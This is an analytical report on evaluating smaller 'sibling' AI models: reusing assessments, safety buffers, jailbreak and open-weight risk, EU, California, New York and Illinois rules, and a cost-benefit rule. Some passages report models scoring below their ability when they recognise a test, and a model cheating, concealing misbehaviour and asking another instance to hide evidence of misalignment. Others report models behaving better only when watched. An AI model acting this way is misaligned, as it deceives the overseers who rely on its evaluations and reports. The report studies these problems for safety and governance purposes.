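A test may not affect a flagship model and its smaller sibling equally. If the flagship recognizes the test and scores below its real ability, the sibling may appear to match or surpass it. That odd result could alert the developer to the problem, but only if it tests both models.

### How one error reaches several models

Google relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro for that model and four later ones. If that assessment missed a dangerous ability that all five shared, only Google's extra cyber tests on two of the Flash models could have caught the mistake, and only if it was a cyber ability.

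Suppose a single assessment covers five models and has a 10% chance of missing an ability they all share. If Google instead tested each model separately, with the same 10% chance of a miss each time and independent errors, the chance of missing the ability all five times would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The same team would probably repeat some of its mistakes, so separate assessments would help less than this. They would still help, because evaluators improve their tools and may notice something they missed earlier.

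Google's main protection against test results that understate a model's abilities is its safety buffer. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each hacking challenge, so the results probably fell short of the model's full ability by much less than the gap AISI found between a low and a high testing budget.

The buffer works well when the reference model is far below a threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro was in AI research. It offers much less protection once the reference model has passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3.7 Flash had for CBRN and cyberattacks.

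### When the result is out of date

Even a careful assessment only describes what people could do with a model at the time of the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that after a model's release, someone may discover a technique that shows its safeguards were insufficient. It also acknowledges that there is always another way to improve a model's performance, and that the right amount of elicitation is an open question.

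A model can become more dangerous without any new technique, because computation gets cheaper. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the price of tokens then fell to a quarter, the same money would pay for two more doublings. If the trend continued, the success rate would rise by another 11 points, to about 41%.

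The testing budget also affects how often a developer thinks it needs to retest. AISI estimated that the trend in cyber ability for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that sets its testing interval from low-budget results would underestimate how much its models can improve between tests, and its buffer would be too small.

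Reusing a result makes this problem worse, because the old result has to hold for longer with each new sibling. Suppose evaluators conclude that a flagship will stay below a threshold for six months, even as people find better ways to use it. If the developer releases a weaker sibling after five months and customers use it for a year, the original forecast covers only the first month of that year. The sibling's lower capability adds some safety margin, but the developer has to show that the margin is enough for the remaining eleven months.

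A developer may also change what it counts as dangerous, as Google did when it added its CBRN tracked capability level two months after assessing 3.1 Pro. After changing its thresholds, a developer needs to reinterpret its old results before relying on them again, or run new tests.

An old result can remain useful if the developer checks what has changed since. METR had found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models replicating without permission. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged that nothing critical had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. METR treated the model as a low-risk incremental improvement only after these checks.

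Google DeepMind replies that it monitors its models for incidents in the dangerous domains and applies its risk management process before and after deployment, as appropriate. This is a good reply for a model that runs on Google's own servers, because Google can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model if it proves more capable than expected.

Monitoring is better at finding repeated misuse than rare misuse. If thousands of people use a model for minor attacks, Google will probably see a pattern and can respond. But a single person preparing a biological attack might ask questions that look like ordinary research and do the rest in a laboratory, where Google can't see it. Google might then have no clear evidence until the attack happens.

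### Differences in propensity

A weaker model can be more likely than a stronger one to deceive its users or ignore instructions. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model" at release, which implies that its less capable models were less aligned. This is consistent with the stress tests mentioned earlier, in which GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around a warning more often than Astra did.

Developers reply that a badly behaved model can't do severe harm if it lacks the ability. Under Google's framework, a model below every TCL and CCL poses an acceptable level of risk, whatever its propensities. Google considers propensities when it assesses misalignment, but requires that assessment only once a model has reached one of the levels for AI research or stealth.

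METR, an outside evaluator, partly agrees. It observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehavior, and OpenAI told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. METR still focused on capability because it considers current models' limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than their alignment. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

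This reply is convincing for catastrophic harm, as long as the capability finding is correct and the thresholds cover the relevant dangers. It is much less convincing for smaller harms, because a model doesn't need to be near a CCL to delete a customer's files or lie about having finished a job. Good behavior also matters more if the capability finding is wrong, because it may then be all that prevents the model from using an ability the evaluators missed.

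A developer can respond by testing each sibling's alignment separately, but a good result is not always reassuring. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, a sibling that appears better behaved than its flagship may only be better at recognizing when it is being watched.

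### Jailbreaks and content safety

How dangerous a model is depends partly on how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. In a hypothetical example, attackers get past a flagship model's refusals 10% of the time, and its answers are then useful 80% of the time, so 8% of attempts succeed. Its weaker sibling's answers are useful only 60% of the time, but attackers get past its refusals 30% of the time, so 18% of attempts succeed, more than twice the flagship's rate.

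*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses a similar calculation, multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by an estimate of its ability. It compares models with and without safeguards in two open-weight families, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. In both families, the gap grew with model size, so attackers who removed the safeguards would gain more from the larger models.

This result supports the usual assumption that a small model is less dangerous once its safeguards are gone. It doesn't show which size resists jailbreaks better while the safeguards remain. The researchers also caution that they studied only two model families, whose safeguards were limited, and that they estimated dangerous ability from harmless questions.

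Safeguards can change between two closely related models. In its model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind reported no material gain over 3.7 Flash in the framework's domains, but found changes in the model's automated safety results.

| Automated test | Change from 3.7 Flash (percentage points) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text responses | −0.4 | Slightly better |
| Safety across languages | +5.4 | Worse |
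| Safety of responses to images | 0.0 | No change |
| Tone | +0.2 | Slightly better |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 | Slightly worse |

These content-safety tests check whether responses break Google's content policies. They are not CCL tests, which check for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. Google published only the changes, so a reader can't tell whether the rate of violations across languages rose from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%.

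The decline is probably less serious than it looks. Google reviewed the flagged responses by hand and found that the vast majority were false alarms or not egregious. Specialist red teams found that 3.8 Flash did about as well as 3.7 Flash or better on content safety, and it met Google's requirements for child safety.

Still, nobody could have predicted from the results for 3.7 Flash that one measure of safety would get worse while another improved slightly. 3.8 Flash is an update rather than a smaller version, and developers may change more when they build a smaller model. Testing a new model's safeguards makes sense even when there is good reason to reuse an older model's capability results.

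Google tests every model's content safety separately, which is how it found the decline. This approach works well for the harms those tests cover. For the dangerous domains, Google says it has recently strengthened its safeguards and continues to work on jailbreak resistance, but it reports no results in the card. The multilingual score is a reason to check that the CBRN and cyber safeguards also work in other languages.

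### Cheap, widespread and open-weight models

Developers build smaller models so that more people can use them for more tasks. Google describes 3.8 Flash as suitable for "cost-effective scaling" of AI agents and offers it in the Gemini app, AI Mode and several products for developers. More use means more attempts at misuse, even if each attempt is less likely to succeed.

A low price can also make up for lower ability. If a sibling costs a quarter as much per token as the flagship, the same money buys four times as many tokens. By the earlier arithmetic, those two extra doublings are worth about 11 points, so a sibling that trails the flagship by 10 points at equal token budgets will match it at equal spending. A developer that compares the two models only at equal token budgets would call the sibling weaker, but an attacker with a fixed amount of money would have no reason to prefer the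 flagship.

This works only where extra attempts help. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between targets that an attacker can reset and those that change with each attempt. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can try as often as they like, while a live system may lock an account after a few failures. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges. They thought that many attempts might be feasible against downloaded code but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

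A model below every threshold can still be capable enough to cause harms that add up, such as large numbers of ordinary frauds. It can also be capable enough when it rarely succeeds but attackers can keep trying. If a harm needs a skill the model doesn't have at all, even a million attempts won't help, because the chance of success is zero.

Open-weight models carry a further risk because users can modify them. Wei and colleagues improved a 32-billion-parameter open model's score on a set of high-school hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to its baseline. They used the equivalent of only eight hours of computing on one advanced chip and had no help from a stronger model. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a proper assessment of an open-weight model should include the changes attackers could feasibly make.

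OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, then compared the modified model with o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold. In biology, the modified gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and no version beat o3. The researchers thought this was because the model already had extensive training as an agent, and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management.

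OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could produce with a reference model below the threshold, which is a stronger argument than a comparison between two released models. But it tested only the larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, so any conclusion about the 20-billion-parameter model is an inference. That inference seems reasonable, because to reach the threshold an attacker would have to make the smaller model more capable than OpenAI's own researchers made the larger one.

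The researchers acknowledge that they may not have found the limit of the model's capabilities, because their training dataset was small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might add back biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence that restoring this knowledge might not help much. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

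Safety buffers and monitoring protect the public much less after a developer releases a model's weights. The developer can't monitor how the copies are used, and can't add safeguards to them or take them back, so the original buffer has to cover every later improvement in tools and training. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each open-weight release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because several releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

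## What do laws and codes require for a sibling model?

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025) sets out the European Union's test for deciding when one model is about as safe as another. California, New York and Illinois have no such test. Their laws mainly require large developers to publish frontier safety frameworks and follow them, so a sibling model needs its own evaluation only if its developer's framework calls for one.

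Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show this in another way.

The safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A much weaker sibling may therefore fall outside the chapter. A developer must identify a covered model's risks, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable before putting the model on the EU market. If they aren't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again.

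### The test for a similarly safe model

Appendix 2 of the Code compares a new model with a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards.
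2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

An older model can therefore serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models then on the EU market. o3 could therefore qualify if it met the other two conditions. This exemption will matter less as models improve, because fewer new models will score as low as o3.

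The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models to use them as a reference. The developer can also use another company's model, but only if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it also meets three conditions:

- **Risk scenarios:** after identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
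- **Benchmark scores:** on relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all lower than the reference model's or equal to them, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- **Known differences:** the developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

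This test covers more than the capability argument developers usually make. A sibling that scores lower on every benchmark could still fail if its developer knows it is much easier to jailbreak.

The benchmark condition is strict because it must hold on all the benchmarks. If a sibling is exactly as capable as its reference model, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of ten benchmarks, the sibling would score lower on all ten only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Without the allowance for negligible error, almost no sibling of similar ability could pass. A developer could make the condition easier to meet by running fewer benchmarks, but it has to justify its choice to the AI Office.

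### How wide the safety margin might be

A simple calculation shows how wide the Code's required safety margin might be. If both models score about 50% on a benchmark of 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5 points.

A sibling that scores 1 point lower could then easily be the stronger model. To be 95% confident that it isn't, the developer would need a measured gap of about 8 points (1.645 × 5). A smaller gap would be enough if both models answered the same questions, because part of the error would cancel out.

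The margin conflicts with the allowance for negligible error, which lets a sibling score slightly higher than its reference model. Samwald and colleagues don't explain how to combine the two.

Measure 4.1 of the Code also requires the reference model's own assessment to include a margin for under-elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguard failures. These two margins correspond roughly to U and E in the safety-margin inequality.

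The conditions for reference models also seem to rule out the chains of comparisons in which small gains build up. A model released since July 2025 can become a reference only after the full assessment, so a sibling that skipped part of it doesn't qualify. On this reading, a developer that cleared model B by comparing it with model A would have to compare model C with A rather than B.

### One risk at a time

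A model counts as similarly safe only for a particular risk. Every signatory must consider four risks: CBRN attacks, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a sibling qualifies as similarly safe for CBRN but not for cyberattacks, its developer can skip the external evaluation for CBRN but not the one for cyberattacks. The wording doesn't prevent a developer from using different reference models for different risks.

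### What the status changes

| Duty | Ordinary covered model | Similarly safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | By the developer and by independent external evaluators | By the developer |
| Access for external evaluators after release | Free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models | Not required |
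| Published summary of the Model Report | Required if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The exemption from six-monthly updates applies only if the model is similarly safe for every risk that the developer has identified. The clause on publication doesn't include this condition, though it would make little sense to exempt a model that is similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

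If all of a developer's models are similarly safe, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either. This exemption is unlikely to help a company that releases frontier models.

"Similarly safe" status doesn't expressly exempt a developer from running its own evaluations. Measure 3.2 calls for evaluations of each identified risk and makes no exception for similarly safe models, although the clauses on external evaluators do make one. On a literal reading, **a sibling with this status still needs its own dangerous-capability evaluation**, with elicitation at least as good as relevant attackers could achieve. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations.

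The literal reading of the Code is stronger than a looser one, because Measure 1.2 allows a developer to reuse parts of "the model's previous" assessments, which seems to mean earlier work on the same model. A developer could still argue for the looser reading. In the Code's opening principles, Samwald and colleagues write that companies need not repeat assessments that are "still appropriate" to a model's risks. The developer might also claim that the lightweight benchmarks in Appendix 2 are sufficient, since they are evaluations under Measure 3.2. In practice, the AI Office may accept less than the literal reading requires.

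The developer must still run lighter evaluations at set points, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report, which the public may never see, explaining how the reference model and the sibling each meet their conditions and why no external evaluator took part.

The Code has a separate rule for updates that count as new versions of the same model. If further training, new tools or more computation could materially undermine the original safety justification, the developer must complete a full assessment and update its Model Report before releasing the change. Google's rule for later versions is similar, but under the Code a regulator receives the justification.

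The main argument for these exemptions is that they let external evaluators concentrate on frontier models. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* presents the clause as one of the ways the Code does this. The main drawback is that the developer loses an outside check just when it is relying on its own judgment about which benchmarks are relevant and which differences are material. The AI Office can ask for detailed results and more samples of the model's answers, but that is not the same as an outside test of the model.

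### When a reference model loses its status

A reference model can lose its status if, for example, new evidence shows that evaluators missed a dangerous ability. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each sibling that relied on it. If it doesn't, it must treat the sibling as an ordinary covered model and complete the steps it had skipped.

A developer can release several models in six months. Google released four other Gemini models in the slightly shorter period between its full assessments of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash. Even before the deadline, Measure 4.2 requires a developer that no longer finds a sibling's risks acceptable to take appropriate action, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.

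### An exercise: Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro

If the test is applied to Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 3.1 Pro as the reference model, the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. This exercise uses published scores and does not describe how Google classified either model under the Code.

Because 3.1 Pro was released after July 2025, it could serve as a reference only if it had undergone a full assessment under the Code and the AI Office had its Model Report.

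3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on ten benchmarks. If all ten were relevant, 3.6 Flash would fail the Code's benchmark condition unless the gains were minor and didn't materially increase the risk. But the Code doesn't define "relevant", and a benchmark can be relevant to one risk and not to another.

| Risk | Published benchmarks that might be relevant | Stronger model | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
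| Cyberattacks | DeepSWE | 3.6 Flash | It tests building software, not attacking it |
| Loss of control | MLE-Bench, OSWorld-Verified | 3.6 Flash | Neither tests whether a model can evade oversight |
| CBRN | None | Unknown | Google's cards have no biology scores for 3.1 Pro |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Unknown | The published benchmarks don't test persuasion |

MLE-Bench is the hardest benchmark to dismiss because Samwald and colleagues list the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and the autonomous improvement of AI models as a possible cause of loss of control.

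The Code's exception covers only "minor" gains, and 3.6 Flash's 50% higher score on MLE-Bench isn't minor in the ordinary sense, though Google could argue that it didn't materially increase the risk. Google's own definition of a material gain is more permissive, so a model could pass Google's screening check and fail the test in Appendix 2.

Appendix 2 requires a comparison with the reference model. Google's extra cyber tests compared 3.6 Flash with the CCL instead, so they wouldn't show whether 3.6 Flash meets the appendix's conditions. The stronger safeguards on 3.6 Flash would help it meet the condition on known differences but not the one on benchmark scores.

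Whether 3.6 Flash is similarly safe depends partly on results that Google hasn't published. If both models took lightweight tests of hacking, biology and persuasion, and 3.6 Flash scored no higher, it might be similarly safe for those risks despite its lead on general benchmarks. If it wasn't similarly safe for one of them, Google could still release it after the ordinary process, including an external evaluation for that risk.

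### California: enforcing the developer's own rules

California's SB 53 applies to new frontier models and to "substantially modified" versions of existing ones. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a model card, no later than the model's release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

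SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework rather than any particular test. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. If it allows a screening check instead of a full assessment for a sibling model, the developer can apparently report only the outcome of that check.

If a large developer skips an evaluation that its framework requires, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A developer that follows a weak framework faces no such penalty. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

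Vague wording makes the duty harder to enforce. For example, Google's trigger for a new full assessment depends on what Google believes about an improvement. To prove a violation, the Attorney General would probably have to show that Google thought the trigger was met and skipped the assessment anyway.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that claims a sibling has "no material gains" could break this rule unless it made the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

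The legislature had considered a stricter bill, but amendments removed its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and excluded models below the law's compute threshold (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

### How the compute threshold treats small models

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Whether a small sibling counts as a frontier model therefore depends on how the developer made it.

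| Model | How the developer made it | Operations that count | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Trained from scratch | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Quantized flagship | Stored the same weights less precisely | At least 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Updated mid-range model | Fine-tuned an older model: 0.9 × 10²⁶ + 0.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Distilled small model | Trained a new model on the flagship's answers | 5 × 10²⁴ | Probably not |

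The distilled model probably falls outside the definition because the developer trained a new model instead of modifying the flagship. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the computation used to generate the flagship's answers counts. If the developer had cut the flagship down and continued training it, the computation from the flagship's original training run would count. A developer could therefore have different legal duties for two small models with the same abilities.

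Because all the computation counts, a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work into stages. But the threshold is a poor guide to danger when distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to another model with a small fraction of the computation. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

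SB 53's whistleblower protections cover catastrophic risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including a distilled model below the threshold. An employee who assesses such risks could therefore report a dangerous small model to the Attorney General with legal protection. The developer must report critical safety incidents only when they involve frontier models, though the law encourages it to report others.

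Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the threshold currently covers a handful of models and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### What New York and Illinois add

An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version that limited this rule to distilled models with computing costs above $5 million.

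That rule never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill's duties for large models were broad and not specific enough. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's compute definition and no longer mentions distillation.

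Like California, New York requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it is stricter in other ways. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risk thresholds and modified models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, so it might clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

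The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same trigger and compute threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that under the act, large developers must also hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, which neither of the other states requires.

An auditor checking compliance could find that a developer had skipped a test its framework required for a sibling model. But the audit doesn't itself test models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer might pass it with a framework that seldom requires such tests for siblings.

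When someone modifies an open-weight model, it can be unclear who is responsible for the new version. Under an amendment to Illinois SB 315 that the state Senate adopted in May 2026, a company isn't the developer of a modified version if an unaffiliated person made it.

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, comes closer to the European test. It would exempt a developer from certain duties if the developer foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the model and one it had already evaluated. That clause has no benchmark condition or safety margin, so it would leave more to the developer's judgment than Appendix 2 does.

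### Legal force at the end of 2026

| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | European Commission, through the AI Office | None under the Code itself; fines under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
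| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York's Attorney General, plus the new office for disclosure filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits and some other duties start in 2028 | Illinois' Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* expected the AI Office to enforce the rules gradually, focusing on some areas first.

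The American laws are less secure because Congress could override them. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

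## When is a separate evaluation worth its cost?

The law often leaves a developer to judge whether a full assessment of a sibling model is worthwhile. That depends on what the assessment costs, how likely it is to find a danger, and whether the developer would act on the result.

### What a full assessment costs

Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days (four weeks) appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. Google published its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash 14 business days after its card for 3.7 Flash, so a four-week evaluation that began when 3.7 Flash was released would still have been running when 3.8 Flash came out. Google cleared six Gemini 3 models by comparison. A single team evaluating them one after another, at four weeks each, would have needed more than five months.

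Developers also need evaluators who are hard to find. Under the Code, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. They also need computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that can make a model look weaker than it is.

Published prices give some idea of what evaluations cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article, collects the costs of running automated tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports what an evaluation company would have to pay for secret software flaws to build a harder hacking benchmark. METR (2026) published an organizer's account of a laboratory trial run by Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories. This is apparently the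 trial whose preliminary results Google considered when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

| Item | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | $140 to $840 in computing | Hugging Face |
| One run of MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine agent benchmarks on nine models, one run each | About $40,000 | Hugging Face |
| The same with eight runs each | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |
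| One unpublished software flaw | $50,000 to $100,000 | Axios |
| Virology benchmark VCT | About $400,000 | METR |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | $1.9 million | METR |
| Biology benchmark LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | METR |

Developers can reuse a benchmark on later models, while a trial measures only the models its participants used. These figures exclude expert red teaming. Ten specialists working 20 days each at an assumed $1,500 a day would cost $300,000.

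Google's cyber test is another rough example. It would take 3,750 attempts to try each of the 50 challenges 75 times. At $10 each, the average that Britain's AI Security Institute reported for its own long attempts, they would cost $37,500.

The organizer of the Active Site trial thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during that time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also concludes that the time and expense of such studies place "a hard limitation" on their role in ongoing risk assessment.

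### The case for testing fewer models

Developers argue that evaluators should focus on where the risk is highest. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists how close a model is to capability thresholds among the factors that should determine the mix of outside testing. It also describes "relative capability assessments" as a common method. In its example, a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release.

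Repeating a test on a weaker model may also reveal very little. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models tests as ordered by how dangerous a capability each one detects. If a model's capability rises from 40 to 47 on this scale, only the tests between those levels can give new results, because the earlier model already passed the easier tests and the new one will still fail the harder ones. A sibling model at 35 would not pass any test that the earlier model had failed.

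This argument holds only if all the tests in a domain can be ranked in a single order of difficulty. That may not be possible if a sibling model has had extra training in one skill, such as virology.

Testing one model also leaves evaluators less time for others. According to Axios, some outside testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, and they often share a single access point with strict usage limits. A week spent on a much weaker model in the same family could have gone to the flagship, whose result may also be used to assess several other models.

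Delaying a release can even reduce safety. Google strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so holding it back for four weeks could have left customers using an older model with weaker safeguards.

A developer can also repeat only part of an evaluation. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evaluators can reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about whatever has stayed the same, but need new evidence about a model's answers when the model changes materially. They should retest more when the stakes are high or the change is opaque. By that standard, an undisclosed mixture of distillation and fine-tuning calls for more testing than quantization.

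### The case against relying on the developer's word

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, although it said the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. A spokesperson told reporters that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards. OpenAI replied that the model introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

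OpenAI's answer is relevant because a new way of using a model can create new risks, but better programming ability might also help an attacker even in an ordinary chat window. The dispute was about what OpenAI published, so the missing card doesn't prove that it skipped internal tests. But because the card was missing, readers had to accept OpenAI's classification without seeing the evidence.

Critics can object more broadly that Google chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, and decides what counts as a "material" gain. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind compared dangerous capabilities with those of 3.7 Flash, but compared some red-teaming results with those of 3.1 Pro. Google may have had a good reason, such as more complete records for the older model, but it didn't give one. It also published no scores for the dangerous-capability comparison.

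*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a governance researcher, criticizes Google for promising to involve outsiders only "as needed", without explaining when or what information they would receive. Google also doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Outside testing doesn't fully answer this objection if the public can't identify the testers. The blogger Zvi, cited earlier as thezvi, hoped that the unnamed groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro were reputable but wrote, "I see nothing to verify that." He thinks known testers should be able to confirm Google's basic claims at release, even if their full reports take longer. He makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluding that "the central principle is trust" because the company can change its policy at any time.

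Testers may also hesitate to criticize a company that controls their access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies provide access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Researchers who wait for the public release can avoid that pressure, but they have to pay for the tests themselves and usually can't test a version without safeguards.

Publishing the comparison would address these criticisms more directly than running more unpublished tests, because a developer could test every model and still publish only its own verdict. The criticisms therefore don't show that every sibling needs a full assessment, nor do they show that any sibling was dangerous.

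### A decision rule

A full assessment is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let:

- p be the chance that the sibling is above the threshold,
- q be the chance that, if it is, the assessment reveals this and changes the developer's decision,
- H be the harm that the changed decision would avoid,
- C be the cost of the assessment, including delay.

The developer should run the assessment if

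p × q × H > C.

The numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier examples, the threshold is 60 and the alert threshold is 50. An assessment costs $1 million and the delay costs another $2 million, so C is $3 million. Without extra safeguards, a model above the threshold has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. Stronger safeguards would prevent this, so H is $1 billion. The assessment has a 50% chance of revealing the danger and changing the decision.

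The test is then worthwhile if p is above 0.6% ($3 million ÷ $500 million). To estimate p, suppose the developer's estimates of capability follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Reference model | Sibling | Chance that the sibling is above 60 | Expected benefit | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 (much weaker) | 0.003% | $16,000 | No |
| 50 | 49 (close) | 1.4% | $7 million | Yes |
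| 42 | 41 (close) | 0.007% | $36,000 | No |

Both close siblings score one point below their reference models, but only the one near the alert threshold needs a full assessment. A sibling that scores 49 is almost 200 times as likely to be above the threshold as one that scores 41. The developer should therefore give more weight to a model's distance from the threshold than to its distance from its reference model.

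Uncertainty can matter as much as distance from the threshold. If the developer compared the models only on general benchmarks, the standard deviation might be 10 points instead of 5. The much weaker sibling, at 40, would then have a 2.3% chance of being above the threshold, and the expected benefit of testing it would rise to about $11 million.

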